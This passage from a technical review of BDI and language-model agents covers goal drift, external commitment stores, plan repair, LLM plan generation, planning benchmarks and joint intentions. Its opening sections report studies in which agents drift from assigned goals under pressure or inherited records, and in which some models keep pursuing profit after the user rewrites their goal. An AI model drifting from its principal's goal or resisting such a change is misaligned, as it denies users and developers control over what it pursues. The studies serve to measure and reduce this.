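Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for goal drift. Padding the context with a meaningless repeated word caused much less drift than a long first phase in most cases, which suggests that the goal does not fade simply because it is far back in the context window. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their previous behaviour, though most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Finally, they tested whether some models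 resist drift because they are better at reminding themselves of the goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude drifted more when it took over from GPT-4o mini. But most of these differences were not significant either, and Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o mini.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds. The researchers then had models take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted, with its record in their context windows. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Other models recognised the correct goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the trading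 experiment. This matters in practice because one agent often continues another's work.

The researchers also tested whether a model can drop a goal when it should. After the model had pursued profit for 15 rounds, they rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal and left the rest of the record unchanged. GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude switched reliably with extended reasoning.

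A Jason agent continues with a goal because the goal is on its intention stack. These models seem to have continued with whatever their context windows recorded them doing, whether or not it was still the goal. This tendency could explain both why they drifted from their goals and why they failed to switch goals when they should have. It would also explain why a longer record made switching harder.

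The results vary with the task. When the same models had to prioritize emergency room patients, and were told to put insured patients first but pressured to go by medical need, most of them recovered from an inherited record. Menon and colleagues suspect that the task was simpler, but the models may also have had their own preferences about whom to treat first. Resistance to drift is also not always desirable, since few people would want an agent to hold firmly to the goal of putting insured patients first.

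### Keeping the commitment outside the model

If the context window doesn't hold a goal reliably, a developer can store the goal elsewhere and manage it with ordinary code. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent of this kind. A language model proposes goals, hypotheses and actions, but only code can change the agent's recorded state. The code also compiles a plan, stores it and uses it to direct the agent's next action. Arjmandi tested the agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player must discover.

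To measure commitment, the code computed at each step which plan the complete system would have been following. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target. With the commitment store in place, the abandonment rate was 0. When Arjmandi removed only the store, the rate rose to 1, so the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step.

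The evidence for this striking result is limited to one game and three runs without the store. In one of those runs the system never formed a plan, so the measure was defined in only two. The measure also makes a large difference almost unavoidable, because in the runs without the store the code hid the reference plan from the model, and an agent can hardly follow a plan it has never seen. The experiment therefore confirms that code can keep an agent on a plan, but it provides little evidence about how a language model loses a commitment it once had.

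Keeping to the plan didn't help the agent win either. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, with or without the store. A store can preserve a bad plan as well as a good one, so the agent needs a way to revise the plans in it.

Yang's chat system keeps its intentions in a queue, where it can postpone, replace or cancel each entry without disturbing the others. An entry can be a prepared message, such as the good-luck message before an interview, or just a scheduled time for the model to think again, with no wording settled. The code makes the model reconsider every entry before acting on it, so the system is as cautious as an agent can be. This is practical because the system sends only a few messages and has hours or days to decide on some of them. A robot steering through a doorway could not call a large model before each turn of its wheels.

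### Repair, replan or abandon

An agent that reconsiders an intention still has to decide what to do with it. If a booked flight is cancelled, a travel agent program can find another flight and keep the rest of the itinerary, plan the whole trip again, or give up and ask the customer. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026), a preprint by a technology investor, models this choice mathematically.

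The model starts with how far the damage spreads. When one step breaks, every step that depends on it, directly or indirectly, needs checking. If each step is equally likely to break, the average number of steps in doubt, including the broken one, is:

```
α = 1 + R / n
```

Here n is the number of steps in the plan, and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other. In a ten-step plan where each step depends on the one before, all 45 pairs count, so one broken step puts 1 + 45/10 = 5.5 steps in doubt on average. If the same ten steps form five separate chains of two, only five pairs count, and the average is 1.5. A robot with five unrelated parcels to pick up and put down has a plan of this second kind, so one locked room affects only one delivery.

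This count is an upper limit on the real damage. If the travel program finds another flight that arrives at the same time, the hotel booking still works even though it depended on the original flight.

Let d be the share of the plan in doubt. The agent picks whichever of these is largest:

```
Repair:   V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ · D_R(d)
Replan:   V − c_P − σ · D_P
Abandon:  W
```

V is the value of completing the best plan now available, and W is the value of giving up or asking for help. Repairing takes c_R(d) of computation and lowers the plan's quality by Δ(d), because a patched plan may be worse than a fresh one. Replanning takes c_P of computation regardless of the damage. D_R(d) and D_P measure how much each option changes the existing plan, and σ is the loss that each unit of change causes for people or programs relying on the old plan.

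Tewari proves that, when the penalty for repair rises with the damage, repair is better than replanning up to some threshold and worse beyond it. An example shows how the threshold moves. Suppose a plan has ten steps. The agent loses one point for each step in doubt if it repairs the plan, which changes only those steps, and four points if it replans, which changes all ten. If nobody relies on the plan, repair is better when fewer than four steps are in doubt. If someone else also loses one point for each changed step, repairing k steps loses 2k points in total and replanning loses 14, so repair is better when fewer than seven steps are in doubt. If, in addition, completing the goal is worth only 12 points and giving up is worth nothing, replanning is no longer worthwhile. The agent should then repair the plan when fewer than six steps are in doubt and abandon the goal when more than six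 are.

Measuring the damage also uses resources, so in this model it is worth doing only if the result could fall on either side of the threshold. An agent that already knows the damage is severe should replan without measuring it, provided that replanning is worth more than giving up. Schut and Wooldridge's rule for deliberation rests on the same idea, that information has no value to an agent that will do the same thing whatever it learns.

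Each repair can make a plan harder to adapt, an effect Tewari calls patch debt. A well-managed agent may therefore keep a plan it would never choose if it were starting over, because changing the plan is still more trouble than tolerating its faults. It rebuilds the plan once the accumulated patch debt outweighs what another repair would save.

Few agents could supply all these numbers. A program can count dependencies only if its plan records them, and a language model's to-do list often leaves them out. In Jason, the intention stack shows which subgoal serves which goal, but not whether one step relies on the effects of an earlier one. Someone also has to choose σ, and the best decision may depend heavily on its value.

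### What commitment is for when replanning is cheap

Bratman and his colleagues defended commitment largely as a way to save reasoning. A language model can write a new plan in seconds, which seems to remove much of the need for commitment. In Tewari's model, as the effort of replanning approaches zero, repairing a plan can be better than writing a new one only if σ is positive. In the example above, effortless replanning would always be better if nobody relied on the old plan. If each changed step lost someone else a point, repair would be better when fewer than five steps were in doubt. On this view, an agent that can plan without effort should keep an old plan only for the sake of those who rely on it, perhaps because the agent has made them a promise or a supervisor has approved the plan.

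This conclusion depends on the model's assumption that replanning finds the best plan available, which is doubtful for language models because they may give different answers to the same question. Suppose the delivery robot is halfway between two equally good doors and asks a language model for a new route after every metre. If the answers vary, the robot may turn round repeatedly and never arrive, even though every route is sensible. Keeping to its first choice would get the parcel delivered. Commitment protects the robot from its own inconsistency here, and would do so even if there were no other agents and planning took no time or computation.

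Commitment also protects an agent from pressure. Each time the fund manager in Arike and colleagues' experiment reconsiders its goal, the latest persuasive email could change it. Reducing the computation needed for deliberation does not prevent this, and could make the problem worse by allowing the agent to deliberate more often.

Easy replanning therefore weakens the case for keeping a particular plan much more than the case for keeping a goal. Rao and Georgeff were interested in agents that are open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. For many language-model agents, a better default may be the reverse, where the agent can change its plan but not its goal. The user still has to be able to change the goal, which some of Menon and colleagues' models failed to allow. A developer could keep the goal in a store that accepts changes only from the user, and could prove from the code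 that no email or tool result can overwrite it. The developer would still have to test whether the model acts on the stored goal.

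## Where plans come from: programmers, planners and language models

The main practical limit of a classical BDI program is that its programmer has to foresee every situation the agent will meet. Suppose the delivery robot finds both doors closed, but the wall has an open hatch and the robot has an action for passing parcels through hatches. The robot won't use the hatch, because no plan rule connects that action with making a delivery. It has no applicable plan for its goal of reaching the room, so the goal fails.

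Agiollo and Omicini note in their survey that most BDI systems still use plans fixed in advance. Fixed plans are quick to choose and easy to read, but a gap in the rules may go unnoticed until the agent encounters it. Researchers have therefore long tried to let agents make their own plans.

### Adding a classical planner

A classical planner searches for a plan instead of looking one up. It starts from a description of the current state s0 and a goal, and uses a function γ that predicts what each action does:

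```
γ(s, a)  =  the state after doing action a in state s,
            or undefined if a is impossible there

A plan a1, a2, ..., aT is valid if
   s1 = γ(s0, a1),  s2 = γ(s1, a2),  ...,  sT = γ(sT-1, aT)  are all defined
   and sT satisfies the goal.
```

Such a planner could discover the hatch by itself. But to compute γ, it needs the preconditions and effects of every action, which programmers usually write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives an example in which a truck can drive to a city only from a connected one (the precondition), and driving changes the truck's location (the effect).

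BDI programs usually lack the action descriptions that planners need. In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents*, Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues describe an action in AgentSpeak(L) as basically a name for a lower-level software or hardware function. The program doesn't record what go_to(front) requires or changes, and this may be hard to specify if people keep blocking the corridor. A planner also needs a description of the desired state, whereas !deliver may be only a label that triggers a rule. Planners tend to return a fixed sequence of actions, while a BDI plan can leave open how to achieve a subgoal until the agent reaches it.

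With a planner, the programmer no longer has to foresee each situation but must describe each action correctly. This works well for a robot with a few reliable actions and many possible floor plans, but poorly when the results of actions depend on other people or faulty equipment.

Hierarchical planning is closer to BDI because it breaks a task into subtasks. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) describes how Sardina and colleagues used it to let BDI agents look ahead. Before acting, the agent expands a plan into subplans to check whether its rules can be combined to reach the goal. This can stop the agent from starting something it cannot finish, but someone still has to define the subtasks in advance.

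### A rule for every state of belief

Léveillé's own method derives plan rules from formulas in alternating-time temporal logic, a logic for reasoning about strategies. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p means that the group of agents A has a strategy that will eventually make p true, whatever the other agents do. Given such a formula and a model of the environment, a model checker can return a strategy if one exists. Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, runs the model checker for every belief state the agent could be in and turns the results into AgentSpeak rules.

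The test was a small game on a grid of four rows and three columns. Two agents have to stand on the same treasure and mine it together. Each can mine only once, sees only its own row and column, and may be unsure where it is. ATLantis generated 11,025 rules for one of the agents in just under five minutes. We can reconstruct this number by counting the agent's possible beliefs. It can narrow a position to any set of one or more rows and any set of one or more columns, which gives 15 sets of rows and 7 sets of columns. It has such beliefs about both agents' positions, so the total is (15 × 7)² = 11,025. A fifth row would raise it to 47,089.

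When its beliefs change, an agent in this game drops all its intentions, selects the rule for its new beliefs and carries out the first action. The rules therefore work as a lookup table, and the agent commits to nothing beyond its next move. In the example Léveillé traces, one agent wastes a turn on a move that leaves it where it was, because the model checker returns any strategy that works, not necessarily a short one. The method also shares the classical planner's main difficulty, because it needs a correct model of an environment in which every action has a fixed result.

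### Asking a language model for plan rules

Ciatto and colleagues (2025) try to avoid writing such a model. BDI programmers usually give goals and actions meaningful names, so a language model may be able to infer what move(north) does without a formal description. Their plan generation procedure builds a prompt for a given goal, sends it to a language model and adds the returned plan rules to the agent's plan library.

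Part of the prompt depends on the agent's current state. It explains the goal, lists the goals, beliefs and actions that the agent's program allows, and adds the beliefs, goals and plans the agent has at that moment. The model needs the list of allowed beliefs as well as the current ones, because an agent with no obstacle in view must still have rules that check for obstacles.

The rest of the prompt can stay the same for every request. It contains an explanation of what a BDI agent is, how to read and write AgentSpeak(L), and what the model should return. It also includes an instruction to answer as a BDI agent would and general advice, such as breaking the task into subgoals and reusing existing ones.

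Names alone may be ambiguous, so the programmer can attach an English sentence to each kind of goal, belief and action. For the belief obstacle(Dir), the sentence might be "an obstacle is perceived in direction Dir". The software fills in the direction whenever the agent has such a belief. The model's output lists each rule's event, conditions and operations in a fixed format, and ordinary code converts it into plan rules.

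The rules it returns have to satisfy four constraints:

1. No two rules may have both the same trigger and the same context.
2. Rules should use goals and beliefs that the agent already has, where these help.
3. Rules may also introduce new goals and beliefs.
4. Rules may not use actions that the agent doesn't have.

The last constraint limits what a generated plan can do. If the programmer gave the robot no action for forcing a door, the language model can't add one. Code can verify this by checking each rule against the list of actions. But a rule can still combine permitted actions in a harmful order, such as putting the parcel down before reaching the room.

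### When to generate a plan

The agent can generate plans on demand or reactively. On demand, the programmer puts an action called generate_plan into the body of a plan, and the agent asks for new rules when it gets there. If the model returns nothing usable, the action fails like any other. With the reactive method, the agent asks automatically when it has no applicable plan. In Jason's notation, a single recovery rule can do this:

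```
-!G : missing_plan_for(G) <- generate_plan(G); !G.
```

If goal G fails for lack of a plan, the agent generates one and sets the goal again. Boissier's rule for requesting a plan from another agent has the same structure. The reactive method is simpler for the programmer, who no longer has to predict where the plan library will fall short. It also lets the language model include a subgoal without specifying how to achieve it, since the agent will request a plan for the subgoal when it reaches it. However, the four constraints don't limit the length of such a chain of requests.

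A language model may take many seconds to reply. If the whole agent stopped during that time, it could not react to anything, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend suspending only the intention that needs the plan. The delivery robot could then charge its battery while it waits for a plan for getting into the room. The situation may have changed by the time the rules arrive, but the interpreter checks a rule's context before starting it. A rule that applies only while the hatch is open will not start if someone has closed the hatch, provided that the model included this condition.

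### An agent looking for home

The example that Ciatto and colleagues use throughout is an agent on a grid. It can move in eight directions or stay where it is, and it perceives only the cells around it. Its goal is reach(home), but home is not in view and it has no plan rules. A good language model, they suggest, would return three rules like these, where X stands for an object and D for a direction:

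```
p1  +!reach(X) : there_is(X, here).
p2  +!reach(X) : there_is(X, D)       <- move(D).
p3  +!reach(X) : not there_is(X, _)   <- ?random_free_dir(D); move(D); !reach(X).
```

Rule p1 applies when the agent has already arrived and has nothing left to do. If the object is in a neighbouring cell, p2 moves the agent there. If the object is not in view, p3 makes the agent pick a free direction, move one cell and set the same goal again. Since X can be any object, the agent could also use these rules to find a box.

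Only p3 applies at the start. Its first step is a test goal, random_free_dir, that the model has invented and for which the agent has no rule. This triggers the procedure again, and the model supplies a fourth rule:

```
p4  +?random_free_dir(D) : free(D) & D \== here.
```

The agent can now explore until it finds home. All four rules satisfy the constraints, but they have two weaknesses. Rules p1 and p2 have different contexts, yet both apply when the agent is at home, so which one runs depends on their order. This does no harm here, because p2 would only keep the agent where it is. Also, the model gave the subgoal a name that describes a random choice of direction, but nothing in p4 makes the choice random. An interpreter that always takes the first matching belief could send the agent back and forth between the same two cells.

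### Four models on the grid

Ciatto and colleagues tested the reactive method on this task with four language models, running each five times. The table also shows how many rules each model wrote per run and how many of those used variables, which the researchers treat as a measure of generality.

| Source of the rules | Runs that reached home | Rules per run | General rules per run |
|---|---|---|---|
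| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Reference solution | 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Gemini wrote the largest number of general rules and succeeded least often. Ciatto and colleagues conclude that reusable plans are not necessarily effective. This is true, but the result is not much of a paradox, because the comparison counts general rules rather than measuring their share of each model's rules. Like Gemini, GPT-4.1, the most successful model, wrote only general rules, but it wrote fewer of them.

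A variable lets a rule apply in more situations, but the rule's steps can still be wrong. If p3 lacked its last step, for example, it would be just as general, but the agent would move one cell and stop. Ciatto and colleagues don't say why Gemini failed, and their other measures of quality don't explain the results either. Gemini never misused one of the agent's existing goals or beliefs, while GPT-4.1 misused a goal about once per run and still got home every time.

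With five runs per model, the difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 could easily be chance. The task was also very simple, with one goal and a fixed environment. The experiment does show that a language model can write working AgentSpeak(L) rules for an agent that starts without any. It is weak evidence of which models do this best today, since all four models tested are now well behind the best available.

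### Plans that the agent checks and reuses

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) at the University of Utah built an agent that writes its own plans, checks each step and keeps the plans for later questions (*A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*). They point out that an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 4% of 30-step tasks (0.9³⁰) if nothing catches its errors.

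One test question asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need, at record pace, to run the distance to the Moon at its closest. The language model first describes the type of problem in general terms, such as "task requires computing a ratio". It then writes a five-step plan: look up the pace, look up the distance, divide, round the result and give the answer. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the agent can run them at the same time.

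The plan stores its values under general names like "numerator" and "denominator" instead of "distance to the Moon", so the agent could reuse it to work out how many days a snail would take to cross the Sahara. NatBDI's plan rules have no general slots like these for values.

Each step has a postcondition, such as "ground_belief(denominator) is known". Ordinary code checks about 90% of postconditions by looking for a stored value with the right name. A logic program or, as a last resort, a language model checks the harder ones. If a check fails, the agent makes a new plan using what it has learned so far. After every three intentions, the language model reviews the plan library and keeps, refines or removes plans based on their record.

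The usual check confirms only that a value exists, so a wrong number stored under "denominator" passes. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.0003561723, when the correct answer was 17.

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on 53 of the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires several steps of reasoning and tools such as web search. The agent used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. With three attempts at each question, it answered seven correctly (13.2%), six of them in the first round. With one attempt, it answered five (9.4%), whether it started with no plans or with the 52 plans from the three-attempt run. Those plans should have been especially useful because they came from work on the same 53 questions.

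The stored plans improved some of the reasoning. On the Kipchoge question, the agent with stored plans looked up the right quantities and answered 16.95, which the benchmark marked as wrong because it wasn't rounded to 17. But Lawton and colleagues report no run of Qwen3-8B without the BDI loop, so their results don't show whether the loop helped. They blame most failures on unreliable web searches and poor use of tools. For instance, the agent often searched the web for data that was in a file it had been given.

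### Whether language models can plan

In 2024 there was a good argument for not trusting a language model's plans. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reported that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans were valid on average. GPT-4 did worse when they disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to a classical planner. They took this as a sign that the model was recalling similar plans instead of working out new ones. They also argued that a language model could not be reasoning in a principled way, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is.

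GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at producing them. When it criticised its own answers to graph-colouring problems, its results got worse, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. Researchers have since returned to self-criticism as a way to improve plans, for example in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025).

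Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that language models should generate plans and external checkers should accept or reject them. One possible checker is VAL, a program that tests a plan step by step against a PDDL description. If VAL finds a fault, the model receives an explanation and tries again. Every plan that VAL accepts is valid according to the description, but the system finds a plan only if the model eventually generates a valid one. Within 15 rounds, this method solved 82% of problems in Blocksworld, a standard test that involves rearranging stacks of blocks, but only about 10% in a version with disguised names.

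The claim that language models can't plan does not hold for later models. Corrêa and colleagues gave several models 360 new problems from eight domains, some much harder than those in the earlier tests, and checked every plan with VAL. They then replaced all the names in the problems with random strings. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Type | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
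|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Planner | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it with normal names and nearly equalled it with random ones. The model sometimes recognised a familiar problem behind the random names, but only in four of the eight domains, and in the other four it did almost as well as with normal names. The theoretical argument is also much weaker now, because newer models write out long reasoning before they answer and so can use more computation on harder problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit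 of 65,536 tokens.

These results reverse the models' order in Ciatto and colleagues' experiment, where GPT-4.1 always succeeded and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded once in five runs. Either five runs were too few to rank the models, or writing general rules for an agent is a different skill from solving a single planning problem. A developer who wants a model to write BDI rules should therefore test it on writing them.

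Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models, solved 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the classical planner LAMA solved 34. When a classical planner cannot solve a problem, it normally returns no plan, but a language model may return an invalid one. Planners also typically run in seconds on one processor core, while the models need clusters of specialised chips.

Whether language models find short plans is a separate question. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on very large Blocksworld problems. It solved some with more than 100 goal blocks, whereas LAMA had difficulty at around 25. The reported success rate in this series was about 58%, with only 21% of the problems solved optimally, so Bohnet and colleagues' claim that the model follows the theoretical optimum almost perfectly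 looks too strong.

A BDI agent also needs to know when no plan exists, so that it can drop the intention. Corrêa and colleagues' test doesn't measure this, because it counts only valid plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) included ten unsolvable problems among its 50. The four models tested, including GPT-4o, recognised that these problems were unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts. They gave up on a solvable problem just once in 1,440 attempts.

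The same models did worse when they acted step by step than when they wrote a whole plan first. GPT-4o's best result fell from 78% to 40% of the solvable problems, although an agent acting step by step could have planned from the full description and then followed the plan. One impossible action ended an attempt, and the agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions. These results favour generating a plan before acting, as Ciatto's agent does. However, these were 2024 models without extended reasoning, so current models may behave differently.

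Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, suggest why impossible goals may remain difficult for language models. They gave open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems, and a statistical analysis of the answers pointed to two separate abilities. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to judge whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly improved the ability to judge whether a goal is reachable. In the statistical model that fitted best, the chance of a correct answer is the product of a separate chance for each ability, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. It is an open question whether this also holds for the largest models.

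Jason doesn't solve this problem either. It detects immediately when no rule applies, but this shows only that nobody has written a suitable rule. A classical planner can sometimes prove that a goal is impossible, but only given its description of the actions.

The argument for an external checker therefore still holds, even though the claim that models can't plan no longer does. But a checker like VAL needs each action's preconditions and effects, and classical planners were hard to use with BDI agents because these were missing. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having a language model draft these descriptions and a person correct them, or testing plans in a simulator. For the delivery robot, someone would have to describe doors, hatches and parcels once, and the checker could then test every new plan against that description. Unless the description included sizes, the checker would accept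 a plan to use the hatch for a parcel that was too big to fit.

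## How agents coordinate: messages, joint intentions and teams

Some plans need more than one agent. If the delivery robot passes its parcel through the hatch, a second robot may have to take it on the other side. Each robot has its own belief base and intentions, so neither can rely on the other unless they can exchange information and agree on a goal. BDI researchers therefore had to work out what a message means and what obligations team members have to each other. Teams of language models have the same problems but usually exchange ordinary text, with no exact definition of a message's effect.

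### What a message does to a Jason agent

Speech-act theory, developed by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, treats speaking as a kind of action. People usually say "the door is open" to change what the listener believes, and they say "open the door" to change what the listener does. Listeners work out the speaker's purpose from wording and context. In agent languages, each message has a label, called a performative, that identifies its purpose.

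The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) was the first attempt at a practical agent language based on this idea. FIPA-ACL, a standard released in 2002, is almost identical in concept and syntax but has a different set of performatives. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) gives exact rules for how KQML-style messages affect an AgentSpeak agent, and Jason uses such messages.

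Suppose the delivery robot's building also has a porter agent. The table shows what happens when the porter sends the robot three different messages.

| Performative and content | Effect on the robot's beliefs | Effect on its goals |
|---|---|---|
| tell, open(back) | Jason adds open(back)[source(porter)]. | None, unless a plan rule reacts to the new belief. |
| achieve, deliver | None. | Jason creates the event +!deliver, which starts a new intention if a plan applies. |
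| askOne, open(D) | None. | None. The robot replies with one matching belief, such as open(front). |

The robot's rule for using the back door requires the belief open(back) but does not specify a source, so a report from the porter satisfies it just as a sensor reading would. The reported belief may also last longer, because Jason's sensor update deletes only perceived beliefs. If the door closes, the robot still believes the porter's report until something removes it. The porter can send "untell", which removes the porter as a source and deletes the belief if it has no other source.

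An agent that asks a question suspends the intention that needs the answer and continues with its others. The programmer knows that the suspended intention's remaining steps will run only after a reply. If the agent that was asked has crashed, the intention may stay suspended forever, unless the surrounding software makes it fail after a time limit.

The receiver applies a test of social acceptability, written by its designer, before acting on any message. Jason discards messages that fail the test. For example, a robot might accept facts from any agent but orders only from the porter. An acceptable order only creates an event, so the robot's response depends on its plan library.

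Vieira and colleagues illustrate this with robots fighting a fire. A robot in a helicopter sees the fire spreading south and tells the commander. This new belief triggers one of the commander's plan rules, and the commander sends an "achieve" message asking the nearest firefighting robot to take up a position there. The plan rules turn simple messages into coordinated action.

### Private beliefs and public commitments

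The usual definitions of KQML and FIPA-ACL messages referred to the agents' mental states. In a 1994 definition by Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin, an agent may tell another agent X only if it believes X and knows that the other agent wants to know whether it believes X. Munindar Singh and Michael Wooldridge objected that nobody can check in general whether a program obeys this rule. For example, if the porter is an old database with a KQML interface, nothing defines what it believes. Another company's agent may have well-defined beliefs, but the robot can't inspect them.

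Vieira and colleagues avoid part of the problem by defining messages only for AgentSpeak, where a belief is an entry in the belief base. This lets a developer prove what a message will do to an agent whose program is available. It doesn't help with messages from agents written in other languages, and it doesn't show the receiver whether the sender is sincere.

Singh's answer was to base the meaning of messages on public commitments instead of private mental states. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, write such a commitment as follows, drawing on Singh and on later work by Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti:

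```
c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds,
within the time window δ, unless ρ releases x.
```

If the porter promises to open the back door within a minute of the robot's arrival, the porter is x, the robot is y, the arrival is φ and opening the door is α. Anyone with a record of the messages and the door can check whether the porter kept the promise. Telling can work similarly, making the sender answerable for the truth of its report.

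An insincere promise creates the same commitment as a sincere one, which helps in holding agents to account. But the commitment alone doesn't show whether the porter will open the door. The robot still needs some reason to expect the porter to do so, such as the porter's record or a penalty for breaking promises.

### Why individual intentions are not enough

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, distinguish ordinary traffic from a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate by following signs and rules, but they aren't acting together. A convoy is a team, which requires more than matching individual intentions.

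Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, show why acting together takes more than individual intentions that both agents know about. Driver A agrees to lead driver B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that A doesn't know where B lives, A has to give up the intention to lead, but can speed away without telling B. If B recognises the road, B can pull over to enjoy the view and leave A wondering what happened.

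The convoy can also break up when neither driver has made such a discovery, because even considerate drivers can misread each other. If A makes a turn, B might conclude that A is lost. If B stops because of engine trouble, A might think B now knows the way and drive on. B might foresee this and be afraid to stop.

The obvious repair, treating the team as one large agent, fails when only one member discovers that the goal is impossible. Such a team would keep a goal until its members *mutually believed* that they had achieved it or never would. In a team of two, mutual belief means that both believe something, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end. The member who discovers that the goal is impossible must drop it, so the team no longer shares the goal, but the two don't yet mutually believe that it is impossible.

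Levesque and colleagues therefore require each member to have only a *weak goal*. Member x has a weak goal p, in a team with y, if one of these is true:

```
x does not believe p is true, and has the goal that it will be.
x believes p is true, and has the goal that x and y mutually believe this.
x believes p will never be true, and has the goal that x and y mutually believe this.
```

Two agents then have a joint persistent goal p, which they pursue for some reason q, if they meet three conditions:

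- They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
- They will continue to mutually believe that each has p as a weak goal until they mutually believe that p is true, that it never will be, or that q no longer holds.

A joint intention is a joint commitment by a team's members to perform an action together while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. It extends the individual persistent goal from Cohen and Levesque's earlier logic.

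The duty to inform follows from these conditions. A member who privately learns that the goal is finished or impossible stops working on it, but becomes committed to making this mutually known. So Driver B has to signal on recognising the road. The definition also implies that each member is individually committed to the goal, so B can't abandon the convoy just because B suspects that A has.

For simplicity, Levesque and colleagues assume that team members can always reach mutual belief eventually. Real networks don't guarantee this. If any message can get lost, the sender needs an acknowledgement, the receiver needs to know that the acknowledgement arrived, and no finite number of messages can establish mutual belief. A program based on the theory therefore needs a rule for how much confirmation is enough.

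### SharedPlans

A joint intention commits a team to an outcome but does not ensure that its members choose compatible ways of reaching it. The two robots could share the goal of getting a parcel into a room while one waits at the hatch and the other at the back door.

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus addressed this in their theory of SharedPlans. As Tambe explains in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), a group has a full SharedPlan when its members mutually believe in a complete recipe for the task and each step belongs to an individual or subgroup with a full plan for it. The other members need to believe that those responsible have a way to do their step, but need not know what it is. Most teams have only a partial SharedPlan, with steps still undecided or unassigned.

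The SharedPlans theory adds an attitude called *intending that*. The delivery robot can intend that the second robot take the parcel, although it cannot perform that action itself. This intention gives the delivery robot a reason to help, for instance by sending the parcel's size if the second robot needs it. Agents in Cohen and Levesque's theory communicate when a shared goal ends. With SharedPlans, they can also work out what information a teammate needs for its next step, but this takes more reasoning.

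*The Dynamics of Intention* argues that groups differ from individuals more in how their intentions change than in the kinds of attitudes they need. A single agent can revise its plan alone, but a group has to distribute responsibility for decisions among its members.

### Helicopters that waited forever

Milind Tambe reached these theories after a run of failures. Tambe's group had built synthetic pilots for a military training simulator and given them hand-written coordination plans. These worked with two or three pilots. As the teams and missions grew in exercises during 1995 and 1996, the plans broke down in ways nobody had anticipated:

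- A commander stopped fighting and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position.
- A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report.
- One pilot processed its orders early and set off while its teammates stayed at base.
- A pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so they planned an unnecessary detour around it.

Tambe lists nine such cases. The group first wrote a new coordination plan for each failure, but new failures kept appearing. The group then gave the agents a general model of teamwork called STEAM, with about 300 rules that didn't depend on the task. STEAM runs on Soar, an architecture that chooses among stored procedures much as PRS does.

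With STEAM, a programmer marks a procedure as belonging to a team. Before the procedure starts, the leader sends a request, and a joint commitment begins only if all the members confirm. STEAM also records how the team depends on its members. Scouting a battle position requires both scouts and pilots who wait for them, so losing either group makes the task impossible. Other tasks can continue while at least one member can act. If the team can't continue, its members form a joint intention to replan, and another pilot may volunteer for a missing role.

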